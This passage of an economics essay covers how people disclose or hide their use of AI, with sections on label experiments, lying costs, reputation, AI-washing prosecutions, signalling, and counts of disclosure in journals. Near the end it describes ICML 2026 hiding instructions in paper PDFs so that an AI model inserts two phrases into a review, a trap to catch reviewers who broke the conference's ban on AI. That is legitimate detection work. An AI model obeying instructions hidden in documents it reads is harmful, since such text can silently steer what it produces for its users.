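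Their theory treats Dye's explanation as a special case in which disclosure costs are zero for some senders and prohibitive for others. It also allows for costs that only the sender knows, as may happen with AI laboratories. One laboratory may withhold a result about pathogens because the details are dangerous, and another because the result is embarrassing. Outsiders who cannot see the reason have to judge both silences alike. When the three economists applied the model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that managers had volunteered a good deal of bad news, which they say classical models without random costs would rule out. They estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely.

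### Audiences that trust silence too much

Unraveling also depends on whether real people assume the worst when someone stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game and asked the players about their beliefs. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

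A simple version shows why this is enough to stop the process. Suppose the sender's number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The sender wants the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wants to guess correctly. If receivers are fully sceptical, they take silence to mean 1, and nobody gains by hiding their number. If receivers instead respond to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The silent senders' numbers then average 1.5, half of what receivers guess.

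In the experiment, senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. So misunderstanding the theory does not explain why they concealed bad news.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Someone who keeps losing money by trusting silence may learn to stop, but a reader who mistakes an AI-written novel for a human one will probably never find out.

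Evidence from food labels also suggests that people don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. According to research reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI*, makers of healthier products tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often don't, yet compulsory labels still change what people buy. They would have little effect if shoppers had already worked out what the missing labels meant. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms are also tempted to increase use of their products through flattery and other cues of trustworthiness, without making the output any easier to verify.

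### What do people make of a missing AI label?

Social media platforms offer a test of how audiences interpret silence about AI, because they label some AI posts and miss others. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such material, but they did so inconsistently. Users therefore see labeled and unlabeled AI images alongside real photographs. They may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect.

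Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, a random three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

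Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose about a fifth as much, by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for AI images, which was not. The difference between these two rises was not significant, and the study was too small to settle which kind of image benefits more.

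A rational viewer should believe unlabelled posts somewhat more once some AI images are labelled. With three AI images labelled, nine posts remained, and six of them were real. A participant who knew these numbers but could not tell the pictures apart should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post was real from 50 to 67 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, because participants did not know the numbers and could sometimes spot a fake, but the measured change of about two points in a hundred is much smaller. If anything, people inferred too little from the labels they saw. Pawelczyk and colleagues still warn that a small effect could matter across all the unlabelled misinformation on a platform.

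*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger study, found an effect in the same direction. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts, and partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true, which suggests people confuse the origin of a picture with the truth of the text beside it.

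Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found the same confusion in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study of how AI labels affect people's perception of images. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but participants became more likely to believe unlabelled posts, even false ones. A summary from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, attributes this to heavy reliance on whether a label was present. Participants treated a missing label as evidence for the claim beside the picture, when at best it suggests that a person made the picture.

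*It Works When It Works* found that seeing labelled images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later AI images without labels. The paper attributes this to two reactions that cancelled out. Seeing labels made people more inclined to think an unlabelled image was human work, but also more suspicious of images in general. The balance between the two could easily differ between platforms, which may be why the experiments disagree.

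Labeling a persuasive message as AI-written may hardly change how well it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The three groups did not differ significantly in how far the message changed their minds. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label also had no significant effect on support for a policy, though it made the text seem less accurate and the policy less interesting.

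People do not reliably assume that unlabelled work is human. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the photographs carried a credit, and some of the AI images carried a label. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-generated, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct such mistakes.

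When a work has no label, people seem to judge its origin partly by whether they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that they tend to credit art they like to humans, whatever its source, though the study cannot establish whether liking a picture leads people to think a human made it or the other way round. Either way, silence is safest for AI users whose work is good, and human artists whose work disappoints may come under suspicion. Earlier research found that people distrust AI-written text mainly when they believe that some of the material comes from AI and some does not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon's bookshop as such a setting, where readers cannot verify a book's origin and so can suspect any title, including one written without AI.

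## What can keep an uncheckable claim honest?

If readers can trust neither a "no AI" label nor its absence, honesty depends on what an author expects to lose by lying. Let G be the gain from a lie, q the chance of exposure, L the loss on exposure and m the personal cost of lying, such as guilt or the work of faking evidence. An author who weighs these up tells the truth if

G ≤ qL + m.

In the earlier market for novels, an author who used AI and denied it earned $6 more per book than one who wrote by hand, so G is 6. Suppose exposure would cost her $20 in lost sales (L), and lying troubles her as much as losing $1. She stays honest only if 20q + 1 is at least 6, so q, the chance of exposure, must be at least 0.25. If q is 0.1, lying has an expected cost of $3, which is less than the $6 she gains, so she lies. If exposure were impossible, L would not matter, and she would stay honest only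 if lying troubled her as much as losing at least $6.

### How much is a conscience worth?

Economists long assumed that people have no aversion to lying itself. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, tested this by pooling 90 experimental studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for a higher one. Researchers can't tell which individuals lied, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can measure how far a group's average report exceeds the average expected from honest reports.

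Participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If reporting heads pays $1 and reporting tails pays nothing, an honest group averages 50 cents each and a group that always reports heads averages $1. Participants averaged the equivalent of about 62 cents. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but higher stakes hardly changed behaviour.

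The results fit better with a mixture of people, some of whom lie for very little while others refuse every sum on offer, than with everyone starting to lie at the same sum. But a novelist trying to influence a buyer may have a year's income at stake. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, note that higher stakes do increase lying in experiments where one player's message affects another's decision.

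Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the share of winning draws rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won attracts less suspicion when most people win. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. By this reasoning, authors who used AI would be most comfortable denying it while most others still write without it, and would find the lie more embarrassing as AI use spreads.

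### Exaggeration that fools nobody

People may still exaggerate when lying has drawbacks for them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who wants to seem better than he is, but for whom a bigger lie means a guiltier conscience, more effort to falsify evidence, or a larger expected penalty from a random audit. In the equilibria it describes, almost every sender exaggerates, even though the receiver expects this and corrects for it.

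Suppose authors state what share of a book they wrote themselves, and readers know that authors usually add ten percentage points. If an author who wrote 70 per cent says "70", readers will think she wrote 60. So she says "80", and readers correctly subtract ten. She takes on the drawbacks of lying, and her only gain is that readers don't underrate her.

Authors near the top of the scale have little room to exaggerate, since nobody can claim to have written more than 100 per cent. Those who wrote 92, 97 or 100 per cent may all say "100", and readers can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that some authors at the top will give the same answer however strong the deterrent to lying, although fewer do so as the deterrent grows. The same problem applies to "No AI", because it is the strongest claim an author can make about her own share of the work.

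### Misleading people without lying

Many people who dislike lying are less troubled by a true statement that misleads. In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) showed each participant a random number from 1 to 10 and paid more for higher reports. In one task, participants could name several numbers, and the experimenter picked one of them at random to set the payment. Someone who saw a 2 could report "2 or 10", which is true and pays 6 on average.

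When participants could give vague reports, most did, and the average report rose. Among anonymous participants, whose answers the experimenter could not link to their identity, outright lies also became less common. Participants who were not anonymous were vague more often, but fewer of them used a combination as obvious as the true number and 10.

Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, compared several ways of misleading someone. Senders knew that a hidden colour was blue but earned more if the receiver guessed red. Each could either tell the truth or use one kind of deception. Once the researchers accounted for age, education and expectations, senders were 13 percentage points more likely to deceive with a partial truth than with a direct lie, and 12.5 points more likely to deceive by silence. Pretending not to know was hardly more common than lying.

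In a second experiment, senders knew that receivers would later learn what they had done. Their extra willingness to deceive by silence largely disappeared, but they still favored partial truths over lies by 11 points. So evasion appeals partly because people can deny it afterwards and partly because they feel less guilty about it.

Evasion is also less effective than lying. Receivers believed direct lies more often than any of the evasions, and they believed partial truths more often than silence or feigned ignorance. In Kartik's model, the sender faces no greater penalty for a vague but true statement than for the plain truth, but gains nothing from it if the receiver is fully sceptical. Jin and her co-authors found that real receivers often are not fully sceptical.

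The wording of a question can affect honesty even if nobody checks the answer. A publisher who asks "Did an AI tool write any sentence in this manuscript?" forces an author who used one to admit it or lie. If the publisher instead asks her to describe her creative process, she can talk truthfully about notebooks and long walks and leave out the AI tool.

### When honest people see liars prosper

An honest author who watches liars earn more may decide that honesty is foolish. Suppose the guilt of lying is as bad for each author as losing $8 when nobody else lies, and that this amount falls by $1 for every tenth of authors who lie. If G, the gain from lying, is $6 and there is no chance of exposure, everyone has reason to stay honest while fewer than a fifth of authors lie. Once the share passes a fifth, everyone is better off lying, and the honest authors start to lie too.

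Evidence for this kind of contagion is mixed. Alempaki and colleagues asked senders how many others they thought would deceive. Senders whose estimate was ten percentage points higher were about nine points more likely to deceive. But planning to deceive may have raised their estimates, since people can excuse their own deception by believing that everyone deceives. On average, senders expected about 60 per cent of others to deceive, but closer to 50 per cent did.

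Abeler and colleagues changed people's beliefs directly. They asked participants to imagine an experiment in which either many or few people reported the better outcome. This shifted participants' estimates of the share of others who would report it by more than 20 percentage points, but did not significantly change their own reports. The experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, although reading about imaginary people is a much milder experience than losing a contract to a rival who lied.

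Liars can also drive out honest authors without changing anyone's morals, as they did in the earlier market for novels, so the people with the highest m may leave first.

### Can reputation replace inspection?

An author who hopes to publish for many years risks her future sales if she lies. Suppose she publishes one book per period. While readers believe her, she earns $3 per book by writing honestly or $9 by using AI and denying it, as in the earlier market when nearly everyone else writes by hand. At the end of each period, a liar is exposed with probability q, and once exposed, she never sells a book again.

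Future income counts for less than present income, because people are impatient and careers end. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar earned next period. Honest work for life is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A life of lying is worth V, where

V = 9 + d(1 − q)V, so V = 9/(1 − d + dq).

Honesty pays at least as well as lying if 3/(1 − d) is at least V, which simplifies to

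q ≥ 2(1 − d)/d.

When d is 0.9, the chance of exposure must be at least 0.22 per book for honesty to be worth as much to her as lying. If exposure is impossible, a career of lying is worth $90 and an honest career is worth $30, so the prospect of future sales gives her no reason to be honest.

The calculation also depends on how much an author loses when she is exposed. Authors who openly use AI earn $3 per book. If an exposed liar can join them, she earns $9 on at least one book and at least $3 on each book after that. Even if exposure is certain after the first book, lying is worth 9 + 0.9 × 30 = $36, more than the $30 from honesty, so no chance of exposure is high enough to make honesty more profitable.

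| Discount factor (d) | Chance of exposure needed if an exposed liar earns nothing | If she earns $1.50 per book | If she earns $3 per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.21 | Honesty never pays |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.44 | Honesty never pays |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Honesty never pays |
| 0.67 | About 1 | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |

Reputation therefore keeps authors honest only if readers treat an exposed liar worse than someone who admitted using AI from the start. Pen names make this difficult, because an author with several, such as Coral Hart, can abandon one that readers no longer trust. Tergiman and Villeval mention a similar weakness in finance, where other firms often hire advisers who were caught in misconduct.

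Their own experiment tested how reputation changes the lies people tell. A project manager received three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The investor then decided whether to invest. Afterwards, both saw one card, drawn at random, and a star meant the project had succeeded.

| Manager's claim | True number of stars | Chance that the drawn card exposes the lie |
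|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | 0 | Certain |
| 3 stars | 1 | Two in three |
| 3 stars | 2 | One in three |
| 2 stars | 0 or 1 | None |

More than 92 per cent of managers lied at least once. When managers met a new investor each time, nearly all the liars told lies that the card could expose. When the same pairs stayed together, investors often stopped investing with managers they had caught lying. The riskiest lies almost vanished, but managers falsely claimed two stars as often as before. Those who told only this deniable lie avoided punishment and earned more.

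An author who cares about her reputation can make the same adjustment by saying that every page reflects her own voice, which nobody can disprove, instead of saying that she finished a draft in 2019, when someone may find a file that contradicts her. The investors in the experiment still did better than those who received no messages, because some of the managers' claims were informative.

### Companies that pretend to use AI

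Legal liability increases the loss from being caught making a false claim, and it lets investigators demand evidence that customers never see. Tergiman and Villeval report that in experiments on credence goods, only liability, an obligation to provide sufficient quality, significantly increased honesty. Reputation, competition and the ability to verify what the seller provided did not.

US authorities have used this power against AI-washing. In April 2025, federal prosecutors brought a criminal fraud case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil one. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' online purchases. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

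Customers received their goods whether or not a purchase was automated, but the company had records of how many purchases it had automated, and the contractors knew what work they did. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the automation figures and told employees to keep them secret. Such secrecy can keep investors from seeing the figures, but a company cannot refuse a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or testify, by calling the figures a trade secret.

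In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. The agency imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation, corrective steps and poor finances. A company can thus be fully exposed and face almost no formal penalty, though it may still lose investors and customers.

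Insiders raise the chance of exposure even before an investigation starts. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Suppose each person who knows about a false claim has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If one person knows, q is 0.02. If 15 know, q is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.26, which is enough to keep the author in the opening example honest. If 50 know, q is about 0.64.

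A company that fakes AI has to pay workers to do the machine's job, so it creates more witnesses and records as it grows. A novelist who secretly uses a chatbot needs no accomplice. A court could demand her files, but they might settle as little as Orélien's did.

### Signals that cost effort

An honest person can sometimes prove a claim by doing something that would be too great a burden for a dishonest person. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how education could work this way in the job market. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can reveal ability even if the courses teach nothing useful. Economists call this a costly signal. Stafford writes in *When trusted signals collapse* that the signal must be a greater burden for fakers than for honest people.

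Suppose a tailored job application raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $5. Someone who knows the work can write one in a few minutes, at a cost of $2 in time. Someone who doesn't must first work out what the job description means, which raises the cost to $8. Only the suitable freelancer writes one, so the employer can tell the two apart. If a chatbot reduces both costs to 10 cents, both write one and the employer can no longer tell them apart. In the honesty condition, the work of faking a good application was part of m, and AI has removed most of it.

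Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short-term jobs. Their data covered 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it.

Before language models became common, workers who spent longer on their applications wrote more tailored ones, and workers with more tailored applications were more likely to complete the job successfully once hired. An application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After March 2024, the equivalent price cut was only about $15. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had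 taken less time to write, and tailoring no longer predicted success on the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without informative applications. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 per cent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they fared badly when they could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, but total surplus fell by only 1 per cent, because employers saved in wages roughly what they lost in quality. These figures come from a simulated market in which writing signals nothing, so they do not measure AI's effect on real hiring.

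In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Over the next five months, the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Experienced employers reacted more strongly. The researchers found no change in overall hiring or wages, perhaps because five months was too short or employers had found another way to choose.

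AI doesn't always make a signal less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models a job applicant's or entrepreneur's pitch as a product of expertise, effort, luck and whatever AI adds. The effect on the signal depends on who gains more from AI. Suppose an expert's unaided pitch scores 60 and a novice's scores 40. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's score and 20 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and luck can easily hide it. If AI instead adds 25 points to the expert's score and 5 to the novice's, the gap grows to 40, making the expert easier to identify.

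In a test of the model, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or start-up companies, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and then used ChatGPT to revise it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing whether ChatGPT had been available. The writers' access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4 to 9 per cent and made the judges more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check.

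However, ChatGPT made the judgements more accurate when the writers came from countries where English is not the main language. It improved the experts' pitches more than the novices', possibly because experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to guide the chatbot. The experiments date from 2023, and a better model that needs less guidance could help novices catch up.

A finished novel used to be evidence of effort, because only someone who had spent months writing could produce one. Now that a chatbot can write the pages, an author who wants to prove her own effort needs evidence that AI cannot produce as easily. On Freelancer.com, employers turned to past work. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score on the site and a reply from an employer rose by 22 per cent after an AI letter-writing tool was introduced. This helps workers who had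 built up a record before AI made good letters easy to produce, but a capable newcomer has no such record.

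## How often do people admit using AI, and what does it cost them?

Audiences would mostly believe people who admitted using AI, but people may stay silent to avoid a disclosure penalty, which is the trust, sales or status they lose by admitting it. If they hide their AI use and others find out, they suffer an exposure penalty instead. Experiments have found both penalties, and studies of journals, newspapers and a scientific conference show that people rarely disclose.

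### The price of an admission

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. In every experiment, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of the loss in three settings. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI to grade. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

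Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wordings, such as that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. Even frequent users of AI trusted disclosers less. People with a positive attitude to technology lost less trust, but they still lost some. The effect was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so honest authors still lose trust under a rule like Amazon's.

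Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose a designer would lose $20 of every $100 in fees by admitting AI use, and $40 if a client found out some other way. If clients find out one time in ten, hiding it costs her an average of $4 per $100, compared with $20 for admitting it.

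In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann studied why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment with fictional scenarios and repeated it. Participants saw people who disclosed AI use as less typical of their profession, less committed to their work and less authentic, and trusted them less as a result. None of these judgments is about mistakes in the work, so a more accurate AI model would not necessarily change them.

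Readers also mark down the work itself. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Participants rated a text lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped a human author write it. The drop averaged 6.2 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

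This is smaller than the losses of trust in professors and designers, although the scales differ too much for an exact comparison. Using AI may hurt people's opinion of the creator more than their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but thought the AI user less qualified and less hard-working.

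### Does everyone pay the penalty, and will it last?

The penalty for disclosing AI use varies with the setting and the wording. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026) showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust. A study this small could easily miss a small effect of the one-line version, but if the result holds, newsrooms lose the most trust when they disclose their AI use in detail.

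Disclosing AI use in advertising has helped in some cases and hurt in others, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). *LLM or Human?* describes research in which people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, and disclosure reduced this lead. An advertiser in that position might admit using AI and still do better than a rival who didn't use it.

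It is not yet clear whether the penalty is fading. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) notes that Raj, Berg and Seamans ran their experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. The penalty persisted throughout those 15 months, but that was a short period early in the spread of chatbots, so the results are weak evidence about readers in late 2026. Schilke and Reimann found the penalty again in a follow-up but did not measure a trend. They think the penalty could shrink as AI use becomes normal. A good test would repeat the same scenario every year with new participants.

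The evidence also comes from few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* notes that the studies it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, drew their participants from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. A translator in Romania or a scientist in Taiwan who admits using AI may face a different reaction.

### How many people disclose?

Several studies have counted disclosures of AI use outside the laboratory. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched published scientific papers for statements about AI. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran manuscripts submitted to its journals through Pangram, the detector that also flagged Orélien's novel, and compared the results with authors' declarations.

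The medical publishers BMJ Group and JAMA Network ask authors about AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) counted the answers at the BMJ Group, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) did the same at the JAMA Network. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) used the AI detector Pangram to find AI-written articles, then searched 100 of them by hand for a disclosure.

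| Study | What the researchers examined | Share that disclosed | Evidence of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | 0.1% (76 papers) | Signs of AI about 40 times as common as disclosures in early 2025 |
| AACR | 7,177 manuscripts submitted from January to June 2025 | 9% | Detector flagged 36% of abstracts |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 manuscripts submitted from April to November 2024 | 5.7% | 28–76% of researchers in surveys |
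| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 manuscripts submitted from September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Not measured |
| Russell and colleagues | 100 newspaper articles from summer 2025 | 5% | Detector flagged all 100 |

He and Bu's 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also examined the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. About 70 per cent had a policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. Signs of AI writing grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. This comparison is a weak test of the policies, because a rule that permits AI with disclosure gives authors little reason to use it less.

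Two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, about what we would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure. However, He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before their journal had one.

The ratio of 40 to 1 also depends on an estimate. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43 per cent of papers disclosed AI use, so the ratio implies that about 17 per cent showed signs of it. He and Bu estimated that share from patterns across large groups of papers. Their method can show that far more authors used AI than disclosed it, but it cannot identify which authors used it without saying so.

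AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged about 2,580 of 7,177 abstracts, while authors disclosed AI use in about 650 submissions. Even if all those submissions had flagged abstracts, about three quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure.

Asking authors directly seems to help. At the JAMA Network, where authors must answer a question about AI, the share who declared using it rose from 1.6 per cent in September 2023 to 4.2 per cent in May 2025. That is about ten times the share of papers with a printed statement in He and Bu's sample at about the same time. The two groups of journals differ, which may explain part of the gap. But when asked directly, authors who want to hide their use of AI have to lie, which many people find harder than staying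 silent.

The surveys that researchers use for comparison exaggerate the gap between AI use and disclosure, because they count people while journals count manuscripts. Suppose 100 researchers each wrote five papers last year, and 60 of them used AI on one paper each. A survey would report 60 per cent use, but only 12 per cent of the 500 papers would have involved AI. Survey results also depend on what the questions cover. When *Nature* surveyed 5,000 academics, 28 per cent had used AI to edit their papers and about 8 per cent had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles, according to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*. The 76 per cent at the top of the range comes from surveys about AI use in research generally, which can include uses that don't affect a paper's text.

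Russell and colleagues audited 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and found that about 9 per cent were partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample of 100 flagged articles, five disclosed AI use, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 per cent. Pangram's chief executive co-wrote the paper, so the company has an interest in the result. Unlike a scientist who conceals AI use on a journal's form, a newspaper that prints an unlabelled AI-generated article may have neither broken a rule nor lied.

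### Why a missing disclosure is not always a lie

Detectors flag some authors who never used AI. A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) objected that the suspicions behind He and Bu's ratio might be wrong. He and Bu also warn that their method can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the style of people writing in a second language, for AI-generated text.

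Detector error explains very little of the gap at AACR. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale applied the detector to 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged 40 (0.22 per cent). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 16 of the 7,177 abstracts from 2025. The rate could have risen since if people have begun to write more like chatbots, but it would have to be more than 100 times higher to account for nearly 2,000 missing disclosures.

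More seriously, the detector cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it translated or edited. Authors often think they need not declare editing, and some journals agree. Suppose that half of AACR's 2,580 flagged authors had used AI only to polish their English and believed this was exempt. The other 1,290 or so would have known they had something to declare. If all 650 disclosures came from this group, about half of the group concealed their AI use, rather than three quarters of all flagged authors. If three quarters of the flagged authors believed they were exempt, it is possible that nobody concealed anything, so we cannot tell from the two percentages whether dishonesty was widespread or absent.

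Authors who disclose mostly report light uses. AlFayyad and colleagues found that 87 per cent of authors who declared AI use at the BMJ Group said they had used it to improve their writing. Evidently some authors think such help needs declaring, but many others who received the same help may disagree.

The rules leave room for disagreement about what to disclose. For meeting abstracts, AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require a statement about AI used "to produce new text or other material", and it isn't obvious whether a translated paragraph is new text. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). One reader commenting in Times Higher Education has used voice recognition software, which is also a form of AI, for years because of a disability, and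 would resent having it put in the same category as ChatGPT.

Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company and has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, gives further reasons in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026). Some researchers make up their own rules. One told him he doesn't report AI use if he could have done the task himself. Others don't notice that they are using AI, because companies such as Microsoft have built it into search, email and word processing. By the time they submit a paper, researchers may also have forgotten what a tool suggested months earlier.

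The person filling in the form may also not know whether their co-authors used AI. BMJ Group submissions without a disclosure had almost nine authors on average. If one author drafted a paragraph with a chatbot and told nobody, the submitting author can answer "no" in good faith.

Finally, a count of published statements misses authors who disclosed their AI use only to the editors. He and Bu looked in the methods and acknowledgements sections, where most journals want the disclosure, but a few journals ask for it in a cover letter or through the submission system.

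Still, some authors knowingly hide their AI use. Staiman writes that his company has seen a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts, because authors fear that a detector or an attentive editor will notice. Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, rejects He and Bu's description of non-disclosure as a cautious approach. "I would describe it as a lie," he says in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. He also wants publishers to abolish exemptions for "light editing", because the term has no clear boundary.

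### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

The clearest evidence of broken promises comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose paper reviewers worked under one of two policies. The permissive policy let them use AI to understand a paper or polish their own text. The conservative policy banned AI at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The ban covered only reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, according to the conference's own statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

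The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told an AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of being assigned any given pair. A person then checked every review that contained both phrases, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was commenting on it. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban.

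They caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these, 398 had to review in return for submitting their own work, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers as a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues put the share at about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers under the ban wrote about 53,000 reviews, so the rate of detected violations among them was 1.5 per cent.

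Even this is a lower bound. The trap caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to an AI model and copied enough of the answer to include both phrases, so it missed anyone who pasted in the text without the hidden instructions, rewrote the output or asked the model about the paper without copying the reply. Some models ignored the instructions, although most followed them more than 80 per cent of the time in tests. The method was also public for almost all of the review period, so a careful reviewer could avoid detection.

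Kim and colleagues used two other methods to estimate how many reviewers broke the ban. They surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process ended, and they ran a sample of reviews through Pangram.

| Method | What it detects | Apparent violations |
|---|---|---|
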